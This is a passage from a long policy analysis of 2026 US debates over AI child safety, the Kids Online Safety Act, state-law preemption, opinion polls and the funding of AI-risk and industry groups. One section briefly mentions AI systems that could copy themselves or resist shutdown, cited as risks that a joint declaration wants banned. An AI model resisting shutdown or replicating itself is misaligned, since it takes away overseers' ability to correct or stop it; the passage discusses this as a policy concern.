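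Littlejohn argues that competition will not solve the problem because markets, like rivers, follow "the path of least resistance" and can wash away whole communities. The cheapest way to make money from a chatbot may be to keep a lonely person talking. If so, he argues, government should block that approach and let the industry find a less direct one that serves families better. He takes the comparison from the engineers who keep American rivers from flooding, and uses it to reject the idea that people must be either for or against innovation.

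The comparison explains why one company might not reform alone, since its rivals could take the users it gave up. It helps less in deciding which products to restrict. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors without a federal law, apparently under pressure from lawsuits and bad publicity, so companies facing strong liability might make some of the changes Littlejohn wants regulators to require.

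In The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, Estes contrasts "free-market extremists" with a pro-family side that regards human dignity as the basis of everything, including economic freedom. A libertarian would reply that dignity includes the freedom to choose.

The groups argue for parental choice mostly by citing cases, such as that of the parents in the *60 Minutes* story, who thought their daughter was texting friends. Furniss says that parents should not have to compete with a machine for "the mind of their child", and DeRoche says that AI is changing faster than most families can respond.

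These cases show that parents often do not know what their children are doing, which supports better parental controls at least as much as a ban. Under Cruz's CHATBOT Act, the girl's parents could have read her conversations if they had set up a family account. It is harder to protect children whose parents are absent, uninterested, or unaware of such controls. Protective default settings would help these children, and an age limit would help more if companies could enforce it.

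Toscano and Clare Morell, another prominent advocate of children's online safety, have debated the subject with people closer to the White House. At a conservative conference, they joined Estes and Dean Ball, lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan, for a session on technology and the family. WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI* describes the mood as wary but more nuanced than at another session, where a psychologist called AI developers traitors to the nation.

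Only one of the three parts of the alliance's programme concerns children. The second concerns workers and creators, whom companies ask "to train their own replacements", in Littlejohn's words. The third concerns national security and whether citizens will lose power to forces outside democratic control.

Kelly discussed these subjects at greater length in September, in the Washington Examiner's *AI that works for Americans* (2026). She wanted children and the elderly protected from sexualised chats, suicide coaching and scams. She also wanted AI agents "kept on a leash" so that no system could do damage before anyone noticed. She rejected "doomerism", insisted that America must beat China and praised Trump's plans for an order on AI and national security. Her remark about agents comes close to addressing frontier risk, but she proposed no tests or reporting duties for the companies that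 build them.

### What the polls measure

The alliance and its member groups argue that voters overwhelmingly support them. They mainly cite surveys by the Institute for Family Studies, some run with YouGov, and a poll of likely voters that the political consultancy OnMessage conducted for the alliance on 5–9 March 2026. The table paraphrases the main questions from these polls.

| Poll | Question | Result |
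|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, September 2025 | Prohibit companies from letting chatbots have sexual conversations with minors | 91% in favour |
| Institute for Family Studies, September 2025 | Let families sue if an AI product contributes to harming a child | 90% in favour |
| Institute for Family Studies, September 2025 | Congress should put protecting children ahead of the technology industry's growth | 90% agree |
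| OnMessage, March 2026 | AI companies should have safeguards for consumers and children, or operate without restrictions | 81% to 10% for safeguards |
| OnMessage, March 2026 | A candidate who wants innovation with safeguards, especially for minors, or one who says restrictions would let China get ahead | 77% to 13% for safeguards |
| OnMessage, March 2026 | Ban chatbots from discussing ways of committing suicide with users | 88% agree |
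| OnMessage, March 2026 | Hold companies liable if false or dangerous information from AI leads to harm | 88% agree |
| OnMessage, March 2026 | Hold companies and their leaders liable if a court finds their technology responsible for a child's suicide | 87% agree |

Toscano said he could not recall a poll "so tilted in one direction". Results that lopsided usually mean the question gave people little reason to disagree. Few people will defend sexual conversations between chatbots and children, or tell a pollster that AI companies should operate without restrictions. Cruz and Sacks would not choose that option either. Harder questions would have been whether adults should show identification to use a companion chatbot, or whether Congress should override state laws with weaker federal ones.

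OnMessage's question about two candidates at least mentions one drawback of restrictions, competition with China. But the alliance's candidate supports both innovation and safety, while the opponent rejects all restrictions. The poll also asked whether "billionaires are buying off politicians" to prevent restrictions, and 86 per cent agreed. That wording encourages agreement, and the result reveals little about respondents' views on policy. The alliance's launch statement emphasises support among Republican primary voters but gives neither separate figures for them nor the poll's sample size.

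In the poll most relevant to the fight over state laws, conducted by the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov, Americans opposed preemption by three to one. The December letter, which cites the poll, gives neither the sample nor the wording of the question. The wording matters a great deal because many people have never heard of preemption. A respondent might oppose cancelling state laws with nothing in return but still accept the exchange that the alliance proposes.

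Independent polling supports the general claim that Americans want AI regulated. According to the National Review article, 80 per cent of respondents in a September 2025 Gallup poll would put AI safety first even if that slowed innovation, a result close to OnMessage's. The Future of Life Institute found that 82 per cent of Republicans wanted limits on what AI may do, but it campaigns for such limits and is no more neutral than the alliance.

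The alliance's polls do not measure whether voters care more about AI's dangers to children than about its other dangers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a ranking of worries about AI that puts job losses and the effect on human relationships near the top. The worry about relationships overlaps with Toscano's concerns but covers adults as well as children.

OnMessage's own results suggest the same. About as many voters would hold companies liable for harm to any user as would hold companies and their leaders liable for a child's suicide. The comparison is rough because the questions differ in other ways, but mentioning a child did not noticeably raise support, which was already close to 90 per cent. Voters seem ready to accept broader AI rules than legislators have passed for minors, at least until they hear what those rules would cost.

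### The deregulatory right's reply

Leamer attacked the alliance's origins and also complained about who might be paying for it. The second complaint is weaker because his own group, Build American AI, can also keep its donors secret, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported. Build American AI is the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, the industry-funded committee that supported Donalds in Florida.

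Leamer told Mitchell that the White House had deliberately left its proposal open-ended to make room for conservatives' recommendations, and conceded that preemption would need child safety measures to win over pro-family groups. "Not only are kid protections good policy," he said, "but it's also smart politics." According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Build American AI's adverts also appealed to child safety, arguing that lawmakers could protect children, jobs and intellectual property by setting standards that let American companies win.

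By spring 2026, both sides were asking for federal child protection, but they disagreed about how much of it companies should accept in exchange for relief from state laws. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which favours rapid technological progress, urged everyone to negotiate so that each side could "claim to have won something". His advice is practical, but the alliance's members have reason to be wary of it, because Congress can put a weak child safety rule and a strong preemption clause in the same bill, and states then could not strengthen the rule.

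Other critics deny that the groups needed to fight so hard. Alliance for the Future, a pro-AI organisation with a similar name, argues in *After Reconciliation* that the 2025 moratorium already let states enforce child welfare rules that apply regardless of technology. That argument overlooks laws written specifically for chatbots, the same gap Cantwell had pointed out.

The industry also has far more money. Leading the Future has about $100 million, and in April Sacks and Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, backed another group, Innovation Council Action, that planned to spend the same amount opposing AI regulation. The alliance's $10 million is small by comparison, even with help from newer campaigns such as Humans First and Public First Action. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project aimed at conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog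 Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

The free-market James Madison Institute wants relief from state AI laws as much as Leamer does, but it objects to the child safety measures themselves. Leamer is willing to accept child protections in exchange for a national standard. The institute urged the administration to refuse a deal for preemption that included KOSA, arguing that it would limit Americans' freedom to speak online.

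## The 2026 attempt to trade the Kids Online Safety Act for preemption

When Blackburn withdrew from her deal with Cruz in June 2025, shortly before the Senate voted to remove the moratorium, she said Congress would have to pass KOSA before it blocked state AI laws. A year later the White House was negotiating with her on roughly those terms. The White House would support KOSA and other measures she wanted if Congress overrode some state AI laws. The two sides never announced a finished deal. The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA without preemption in August, and by early December Congress had enacted neither KOSA nor preemption.

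### Two Republican proposals

On 18 March 2026 Blackburn released a 291-page discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Two days later the White House published its legislative framework, a set of recommendations to Congress. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists child safety, copyright, liability protections and preemption among the framework's subjects. The administration wanted Congress to turn the framework into law by the end of the year.

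In the framework, the White House supported age verification but left most child safety details to Congress. It was clearer about wanting to replace the states' varying AI rules with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trump's December order had told his advisers not to propose overriding lawful state child safety laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

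Blackburn's draft asked much more of companies. Duball reports in *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* that the draft would place a duty of care on AI developers to protect users under 17. Families could sue if an AI system's defective design or lack of warnings harmed a child. The draft would also end Section 230, which protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. It included KOSA and the GUARD Act's main rules.

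In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Blackburn argued that the makers of planes and coffee pots already owe their customers this kind of care, and that "Big Tech" was the one exception. She also wanted to protect creators, conservatives and communities. For creators, her draft included the NO FAKES Act, which would restrict AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. The draft would also require audits for political bias and make data centres pay for their own energy and water infrastructure.

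The draft also went beyond consumer protection. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at the firm ZwillGen, told Duball that under it officials could ask companies deploying "advanced artificial intelligence systems" for their code, training data and model weights. She thought no American regulator had ever required this as a condition of doing business.

Blackburn promised "one federal rulebook", but her draft would have left many state laws in place. Leong said its main preemption clause preserved "generally applicable" state AI laws, and she expected state rules on bias audits and automated decisions to survive. But the meaning of "generally applicable" was as uncertain as it had been in the 2025 deal with Cruz. The KOSA provisions would also have let states protect children more strongly than the federal law did.

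By late April, Blackburn's supporters included Mike Davis, who had attacked that deal as worse than the original moratorium. He had objected to giving AI companies an "amnesty", whereas this draft would expose them to lawsuits and new federal duties. The recording industry and three groups that work on the risks of advanced AI also backed the draft, as did Maurine Molak, whose 16-year-old son David killed himself after online bullying.

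### The June talks

In June, Axios reported that the White House had offered to support some of Congress's technology bills in return for preemption of some state AI laws. Blackburn was leading the negotiations. Her spokesperson said the package would contain the Senate version of KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification. Age verification apparently meant a federal App Store Accountability Act, which *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) lists as part of the package.

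The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* reported that Blackburn's package would block state AI laws for three years, but this was probably a mistake. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Axios both attribute the three-year period to a separate bill by Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Next Web seems to have merged the two, since it also attributes the other bill's provisions on a federal AI standards centre to Blackburn's package. Axios gives no time limit for Blackburn's package.

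The White House met interested groups in the second week of June. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, names three conservative participants: the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the American Principles Project and the Ethics and Public Policy Center. The nonpartisan Rape, Abuse and Incest National Network also attended. Officials met separately with companies, reportedly including Apple, Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Kratsios represented the administration, along with Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council and staff from the offices of the first lady and the White House chief of staff.

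Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project went to one of the meetings. He said officials understood that "a robust kid safety package is how you get to preemption" and wanted something that could get 60 votes, according to *White House's new push to block state AI* (2026). His account suggests that the White House saw child safety mainly as a concession it had to make to get preemption. That gave pro-family groups influence, but only over the measures they cared about.

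The package had also become narrower than Blackburn's March draft. According to her office, it no longer contained the GUARD Act or the rules for advanced AI systems. *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (Loesel, 2026) reports that child safety groups at the meetings pressed officials to restore the GUARD Act. None of the organisations Zweifel-Keegan names works mainly on frontier risk, and nobody is reported to have asked for the rules for advanced AI systems to be restored.

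### Who was left out

Bereaved parents had done much of the campaigning for KOSA. *Meta Wants to Co-Opt KOSA to Get Out of Court* (2026), a newsletter from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, cites Punchbowl News reporting that the negotiators shut these parents out. The group feared that Blackburn might give up central parts of KOSA in exchange for White House support. Molak had endorsed the March draft, which she and other parents could read, but they could not judge a trade whose terms were secret.

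Democrats had a similar complaint. Cantwell said nobody on the Senate Commerce Committee knew what its chairman, Cruz, planned to propose, and she saw no need to tie child safety to "bad AI policy". In Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026), Blumenthal, who wrote KOSA with Blackburn, warned against letting the White House form "an alliance with big tech". The negotiators could not ignore Democrats for long because the package would need some of their votes in the Senate.

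House Republicans had their own bills. Guthrie's committee had been working on a children's package for months, and Obernolte had just published his AI draft with Trahan. Axios took Blackburn's talks as a sign that the Obernolte-Trahan draft was no longer the likely route for AI policy that year. Any deal would still have to pass the House, where leaders had rejected KOSA's duty of care in 2024.

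The other parties mainly needed to know how broadly a deal would override state laws, but factions within the White House also disagreed about this, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated*.

### What the states would have given up

Blackburn's spokesperson said the package was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety", a statement that ruled out only the broadest form of preemption. Her office also described it as subject-matter preemption. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* explains that this type of preemption would displace only state AI laws on subjects the federal package covered.

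Even this modest-sounding version could have overridden state laws that conservatives had fought the moratorium partly to keep. Blackburn's office listed child safety, AI copies of people and age checks as the subjects, and the first two include chatbot rules for minors and Tennessee's ELVIS Act. California's SB 53 and other frontier laws would have survived unless the package had its own frontier rules. If the negotiators did not mean to add any, the White House would have gained little of what it had wanted in Utah.

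The two sides of the trade also covered largely different products. KOSA mainly covers social media, games, messaging and video streaming, whereas the states would have given up laws on AI. A state that lost its chatbot law would have gained a federal duty of care for services like Instagram, which might not protect a child using a stand-alone chatbot.

Thayer was more optimistic. Writing in July, he thought Blackburn and the White House were exploring conflict preemption, which he called the most promising option. It would override only state laws that directly interfered with the federal law, and private lawsuits consistent with the federal law could continue. He thought broader preemption would need a much larger package, including the GUARD Act and age checks on pornography sites.

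Conflict preemption and subject-matter preemption could lead to opposite results. Suppose Congress passed the package and Washington State kept its rule that chatbots must remind minors every hour that they are not human. Under conflict preemption, the rule would probably survive, because a company can follow both it and KOSA. Under subject-matter preemption, a judge might well strike it down for concerning the same subject as the federal law. The negotiators released no text showing which version they meant.

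Other conservatives were less trusting of the outcome. Axios reported that children's safety groups were uncomfortable with preempting state laws at all. An unnamed conservative leader with reservations about the compromise told Mitchell it was the White House's "last shot" at winning over part of "the populist AI revolt".

### Meta and the other companies

Meta dropped its opposition to KOSA on 16 June. The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills* quotes Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, which connected the decision to reports that the White House would package KOSA with preemption and the App Store Accountability Act, both of which Meta had lobbied for. Fight for the Future opposes KOSA and wanted to discredit it by association, but its explanation fits Meta's interests, since the package would have reduced the number of state AI laws Meta had to follow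 and made Apple and Google responsible for checking ages.

Tech Oversight Project cites a Reuters report that Meta was also seeking language in KOSA to stop existing lawsuits over social media addiction and prevent new ones. Julia Duncan of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, called the language "pretty clear-cut immunity". Trial lawyers earn money from such cases, so she was not neutral. But Meta had lost two jury trials in March and faced thousands more claims, so it would have gained more from avoiding juries than it lost by accepting a duty of care enforced by the Federal Trade Commission.

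Microsoft, Apple, X, Snap and Pinterest also supported KOSA by then, but not all of their trade associations did. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, wrote to senators in August to oppose KOSA and two chatbot bills. It argued that Congress would replace parents' judgement with "prescriptive federal mandates" based on vague standards. By then KOSA was moving through the committee without preemption, which removed one reason for companies to accept it.

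### The Senate's KOSA and the House's KIDS Act

While Blackburn negotiated with the White House, Guthrie advanced the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, a package of 12 bills. It includes a measure called the Kids Online Safety Act, which lacks the duty of care central to the Senate bill of the same name. Cantwell worried that the technology industry would exploit the confusion between the two.

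| | Senate KOSA | House KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Use reasonable care in designing features, to prevent harm to minors | Have "reasonable policies" to address certain harms |
| Harms include | Suicide, eating disorders, sexual exploitation, bullying, drug use and compulsive use | Threats of violence, sexual exploitation, and sales of drugs and alcohol |
| Compulsive features | Company must take reasonable steps to reduce the harm | Company must provide controls that can limit them |
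| AI chatbots | Left mainly to separate bills | Must disclose that they are not human and offer parental controls |
| Stronger state laws for children | Allowed | Allowed |
| Preemption of other state AI laws | None | None |

Endless scroll, a feed that keeps loading new posts as the user scrolls, illustrates the difference. If a 14-year-old regularly stayed on such a feed until two in the morning, the Senate bill would require the company to consider whether the design was contributing to compulsive use. The company would also have to take reasonable steps to prevent that use, such as adding a stopping point or turning the feature off for minors at night. If its own research showed harm and it did nothing, the Federal Trade Commission could use that research against it.

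Under the House bill, the company would have to provide a control to limit the feature. If neither the girl nor her parents used it, the company would have much less reason to change the feed. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) does not list compulsive use among the harms the company's policies would cover. House negotiators did strengthen the rule on controls shortly before the vote, so that it covered features that "encourage" compulsive use as well as those that result in it. The company could not avoid the rule just by arguing that nobody had proved the feed caused the girl's habit.

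### The House vote

The KIDS Act had passed Guthrie's committee in March by 28 votes to 24, along party lines, according to The Washington Times (2026). Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, said then that it was "handing Big Tech a giant gift". He and Guthrie reached a compromise in late June that added privacy protections for minors and let states pass stricter laws than the federal one.

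Guthrie also compromised on when a company is responsible for knowing that a user is a child. House Republicans had wanted to require actual knowledge, which lets a company accept a ten-year-old's claim to be 18. They agreed to constructive knowledge, which also covers what the company should have known.

On 29 June the House passed the bill 267 to 117. Leaders used a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, and the bill received 11 more votes than it needed. Politico's *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026) notes that the bill contained no preemption of state AI laws, the part the technology industry wanted most. House Republicans had therefore passed a child safety package without trading it for preemption.

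Many of the objections concerned state power. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, voted no partly because 45 attorneys general had warned in a May letter that the bill could stop states from enforcing stronger protections. The letter predated the compromise, and Pallone said he had written the new preemption language to protect state laws, "including those with a duty of care". Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, later said this dispute had been resolved.

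Cantwell was still worried about lawsuits, and said the House's language would have prevented the case that Meta lost in California. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor who spoke at a briefing organised by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, argued that companies would use the bill in court to claim they had no duty to design safe products. A clause that protects stricter state laws does not obviously address these concerns, since many such lawsuits rely on ordinary negligence law rather than a statute about children.

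Blackburn's objection was simpler. She called the House bill "toothless" and said the Senate "cannot and will not accept" it.

### The free speech objection

Loesel, writing for the James Madison Institute, wanted preemption but thought it was not worth accepting Blackburn's terms. He argued that the Federal Trade Commission could use KOSA's duty of care against speech the government dislikes, because the bill does not define which design features cause anxiety or compulsive use. He thought the NO FAKES Act would lead platforms to delete satire and memes before reviewing them. He pointed out that the app store bill would require an age check before an adult could download a weather app or a Bible.

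Civil liberties groups across the political spectrum share much of this view. David Inserra of the Cato Institute called the Senate bill "a dangerous assault on free speech". In The Record's *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*, critics said platforms might remove educational material about being gay or healthy eating for fear of a fine. FIRE also opposed the House bill, although that bill had no duty of care. Its legislative director, Carolyn Iodice, argued that the government may pursue people who use a website to cause harm but may not redesign the places where people speak.

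KOSA's supporters reply that the duty concerns a product's design, not what people say on it. That is a good answer for endless scroll or late-night notifications, which work the same way whatever the posts contain. It is weaker for recommendations, because a platform trying to protect a girl from an eating disorder has to decide which posts about food to show her, and a regulator reviewing that decision is reviewing speech.

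Some conservatives feared what a Democratic administration would do with KOSA, while Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, fears that Trump's Federal Trade Commission could use it against LGBTQ young people, according to his office's *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026). John Perrino of the Internet Society, who has followed the bill for five years without taking a side, told The Record that the meaning of "reasonable" could change from one administration to the next. Congress could reduce that risk by naming specific features, as Utah's legislature did, although a judge blocked that law.

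Critics also expect both bills to lead to age checks. KOSA does not require them, so The Record overstates the case when it reports that a duty of care would. In Techdirt, Joe Mullin of EFF accepts that the House bill's KOSA section disclaims any age verification mandate, but he expects companies facing complicated rules and legal risk to check everyone anyway. The constructive knowledge standard makes that more likely, since a company can be liable for a child it failed to notice.

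Loesel also argued that Congress should pass the child safety bills separately if they were good, and that the administration should not accept them in exchange for "a narrow, still undefined preemption" of state laws if they were bad. Senators soon followed his advice to pass the bills separately.

### The committee votes in August

On 20 July Trump met Cruz and Blackburn in the Oval Office but did not endorse her package. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) describes conflicting accounts of Cruz's position. Politico's sources said he doubted the package could pass the Senate, while Punchbowl later reported that he would support it. The House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left that year.

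In April, Blackburn said her full AI bill was "the vehicle that is set to travel forward at committee" (Mitchell 2026, *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump's Federal AI Guidebook*). But on 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee took up KOSA by itself and approved it by voice vote. Blackburn told colleagues that KOSA had 75 co-sponsors (Casper 2026, *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills*). That is well above the 60 votes it would need.

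The committee approved three bills on children and AI the same day, including Cruz's CHATBOT Act. The second, Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, would ban advertising to minors through chatbots. It would also stop chatbots from using what a child told them more than 30 days earlier, unless a parent agreed to a longer period. Cruz wanted parents to have that choice because a chatbot with a longer memory could be more useful for learning a language. The committee removed the private right of action from Markey's bill, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The third bill would order a study of the risks of AI toys.

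Lee and Curtis's SCREEN Act would require age checks on pornography sites, an older conservative priority. It won a 15–13 vote but failed because too few senators were present. Cantwell said she could not support it as written.

The August votes separated child safety from preemption, at least for now. That pleased Blumenthal and Cantwell, but it gave the White House less reason to push House leaders to accept the duty of care. Cruz said he would seek votes on the Senate floor and keep negotiating with the House. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, who opposes the duty of care, doubted that Senate leaders would use scarce floor time on a bill the House would not accept.

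Parents and advocates were more hopeful. Golin said the two chambers were closer than ever because House negotiators had changed their positions on state laws and the knowledge standard. Molak, who had travelled from Texas to Washington more than 20 times to meet legislators, said her side had "never been in this good a position".

### From September to December

Newsroom America reported that Meta agreed that summer to a social media settlement, which Blackburn's office put at $17.1 billion. In October, CT Mirror's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026) reported that advocates in Connecticut, which will receive part of the money, still wanted Congress to pass KOSA quickly. In Washington, the argument was moving to other risks. Lau and colleagues write that a debate over whether to slow frontier AI development dominated technology policy in September.

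Negotiators had still not agreed on a children's package by 9 October. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, hoped to add a minimum age for social media to any compromise after the midterm elections, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Her proposal would give the two chambers another major issue to settle in the few weeks before the session ends in January.

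The administration had meanwhile looked for a way to preempt state AI laws without Congress. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original.

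Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) report in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. They will probably offer less preemption in exchange for child safety legislation than the White House wanted. The leading House preemption bill is now Obernolte and Trahan's, renamed the FRONTIER Act. It would limit new state rules on how AI developers disclose risks, undergo audits and report incidents, but would preserve state protections for minors. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

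KOSA will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Blackburn will not be in the Senate to reintroduce it, because Tennessee elected her governor in November. As governor, she may have to decide whether to sign the kinds of state AI bills she had offered to preempt, as Duball pointed out before the election.

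## AI-risk groups' work with conservatives, and the money behind it

The conservatives who negotiated over KOSA worked mainly on children's issues. A separate set of organisations, the AI-risk groups, was founded or funded mainly out of fear of frontier risk and had been looking for allies on the right for the same reason. In 2026 these groups brought conservatives into a joint declaration, helped start a populist campaign group and paid for advertisements supporting Republicans. Critics on the right call the alliance a front for liberal donors. Public records support much of what these critics say about the money, but many conservatives held their views on children and technology before they had any contact with that funding.

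### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute is best known for a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to Dawn. In January 2026 the institute brought political and civic leaders to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans to agree on the text of a joint declaration. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article that draws on reporting by The Verge, puts attendance at roughly 90. Emilia Javorsky of the institute said the organisers deliberately left out industry figures such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, according to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

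The institute published the text on 4 March. Steve Bannon and the radio host Glenn Beck endorsed it, as did Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. Michael Toscano and Clare Morell signed it, along with two bereaved mothers, Megan Garcia and Maurine Molak, and the presidents of the Ethics and Public Policy Center and the National Association of Evangelicals. The website invites visitors to add their names, so the length of the list of signatories is a poor measure of support.

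*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has 33 principles. Two are specifically about children, and would bar companies from exploiting them through emotional attachment or depriving them of experiences they need to develop. Several others address risks from frontier AI. The signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. They also want powerful systems to have an off-switch, and a ban on systems that can copy themselves or resist being shut down.

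In most of the document, the two concerns appear separately. One principle covers both, and would make executives criminally liable for banned systems aimed at children and for systems that cause "catastrophic harm". Both also figure in a demand that companies test chatbots before release, as drug makers test medicines, to see whether the chatbots increase suicidal thoughts. AI-risk groups usually want such testing for frontier models, but here they and the parents' groups asked for it to address a danger that parents already knew about. Utah's HB 286 had also covered both concerns, requiring one kind of plan for catastrophes and another for children.

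A conservative who signed because of chatbots therefore also endorsed a ban on superintelligence, a much larger demand than anything in KOSA or the GUARD Act. The institute's polling suggests that signing carried little political risk. In a survey of 1,004 likely voters, 73 per cent wanted children protected from manipulative AI and 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Child protection was only slightly more popular than the superintelligence ban, though the published summary, like the polls that pro-family groups cite, mentions no drawbacks to either policy.

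The institute also launched an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in February, separate from the declaration. Hardin (2026) says in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that the campaign was running in five states. The institute had worked on extreme risks since 2014, but on 9 March it announced that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had told state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI companions.

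### Humans First

Joe Allen, a former concert rigger, covered AI for Bannon's *War Room* programme and was using the phrase "Humans First" by May 2025. That summer he began discussing a new organisation with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and lobbies on AI risk. Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First in California in January 2026, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

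The group started with a left wing and a right wing. Staff at the center asked around for someone to lead the right wing, and a former organiser in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009, recommended his old colleague Amy Kremer. Her loyalty to Trump was hard to question because she had helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

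In March, about 75 New Yorkers of different political views attended a Humans First meeting in a Manhattan church. A month later, the group announced that it would become purely conservative, with Kremer as chair. *From effective altruists to MAGA* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes her as saying of left and right, "Our lexicon is different." Allen, who had wanted a movement outside the parties, left the group.

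Kremer told the Examiner that she became involved because of stories about children manipulated by chatbots, and about adults whom AI had helped to commit crimes or kill themselves. Her group, Humans First, has mostly campaigned on other subjects. In May more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. The group then turned to data centres. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) quotes Kremer attacking both the buildings and the "dangerous AI systems being built within them". Gold's *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (2026) reports that the main demands in the group's October platform were about trade and immigration.

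### Public First Action and Leading the Future

Much more money went into elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it discloses its donors and does not coordinate with candidates. Some non-profits can give to super PACs without disclosing their own donors.

Public First Action is one such non-profit. Two former members of Congress, Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, announced it in November 2025 as a counterweight to Leading the Future. Stewart told Deseret News that his concerns were "privacy, protecting children and testing models before they're released". He had already proposed a ban on social media for under-16s in 2023. His concern about testing came from his time on the House Intelligence Committee, where he saw the military begin to use AI.

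| | Public First Action | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | November 2025 | August 2025 |
| Largest known donors | Anthropic, $40 million | Andreessen Horowitz, its founders, and Greg and Anna Brockman, $125 million together |
| What it says it has raised | More than $80 million by June 2026 | More than $140 million by April 2026, with affiliates |
| Aim | Safeguards, transparency and testing of advanced models | Light national rules in place of varying state laws |
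| Super PAC for Republican candidates | Defending Our Values | American Mission |
| Super PAC for Democratic candidates | Jobs and Democracy | Think Big |
| Must name its donors | No | Yes |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Public First Action its first $20 million in February 2026 and later gave the same amount again. Anthropic also stands to be regulated itself, and rules that suit its way of working could hurt its competitors. The company barred any use of the money to influence federal elections. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reported that Anthropic had given only the first $20 million by June, which leaves about $60 million from other sources.

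Those sources are mostly unknown. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined election filings for the investigative outlet Bellingcat and found that about $24 million had passed from Public First Action to its three super PACs. If the organisation kept to Anthropic's terms, all of that money came from other donors, whose names are not public. People who gave directly to the super PACs had to be named. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that this secrecy badly suits a group whose first demand of AI companies is transparency.

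Leading the Future is more open about its donors but less open about its spending. The Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, complained to the Federal Election Commission in May that American Mission and Think Big had sent more than 90 per cent of their spending to two Delaware companies registered on the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The group says this hides who made the advertisements. Build American AI, whose donors are secret, had about $50 million in cash by the end of August.

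Public First Action's $15 million project for conservatives began in July with more than $7 million of advertising for Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton, Senator Ashley Moody of Florida and Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future had already backed for governor. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that further advertisements would support a dozen Republicans who had voted for tighter control of advanced chips, and members who had kept preemption out of the defence bill. Hawley and Cotton both sponsor the GUARD Act, but Axios did not list child safety among the reasons for choosing the dozen. The two networks both backed Donalds although they want nearly opposite things, so little can be inferred about a candidate from a group's money.

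### What the advertisements were about

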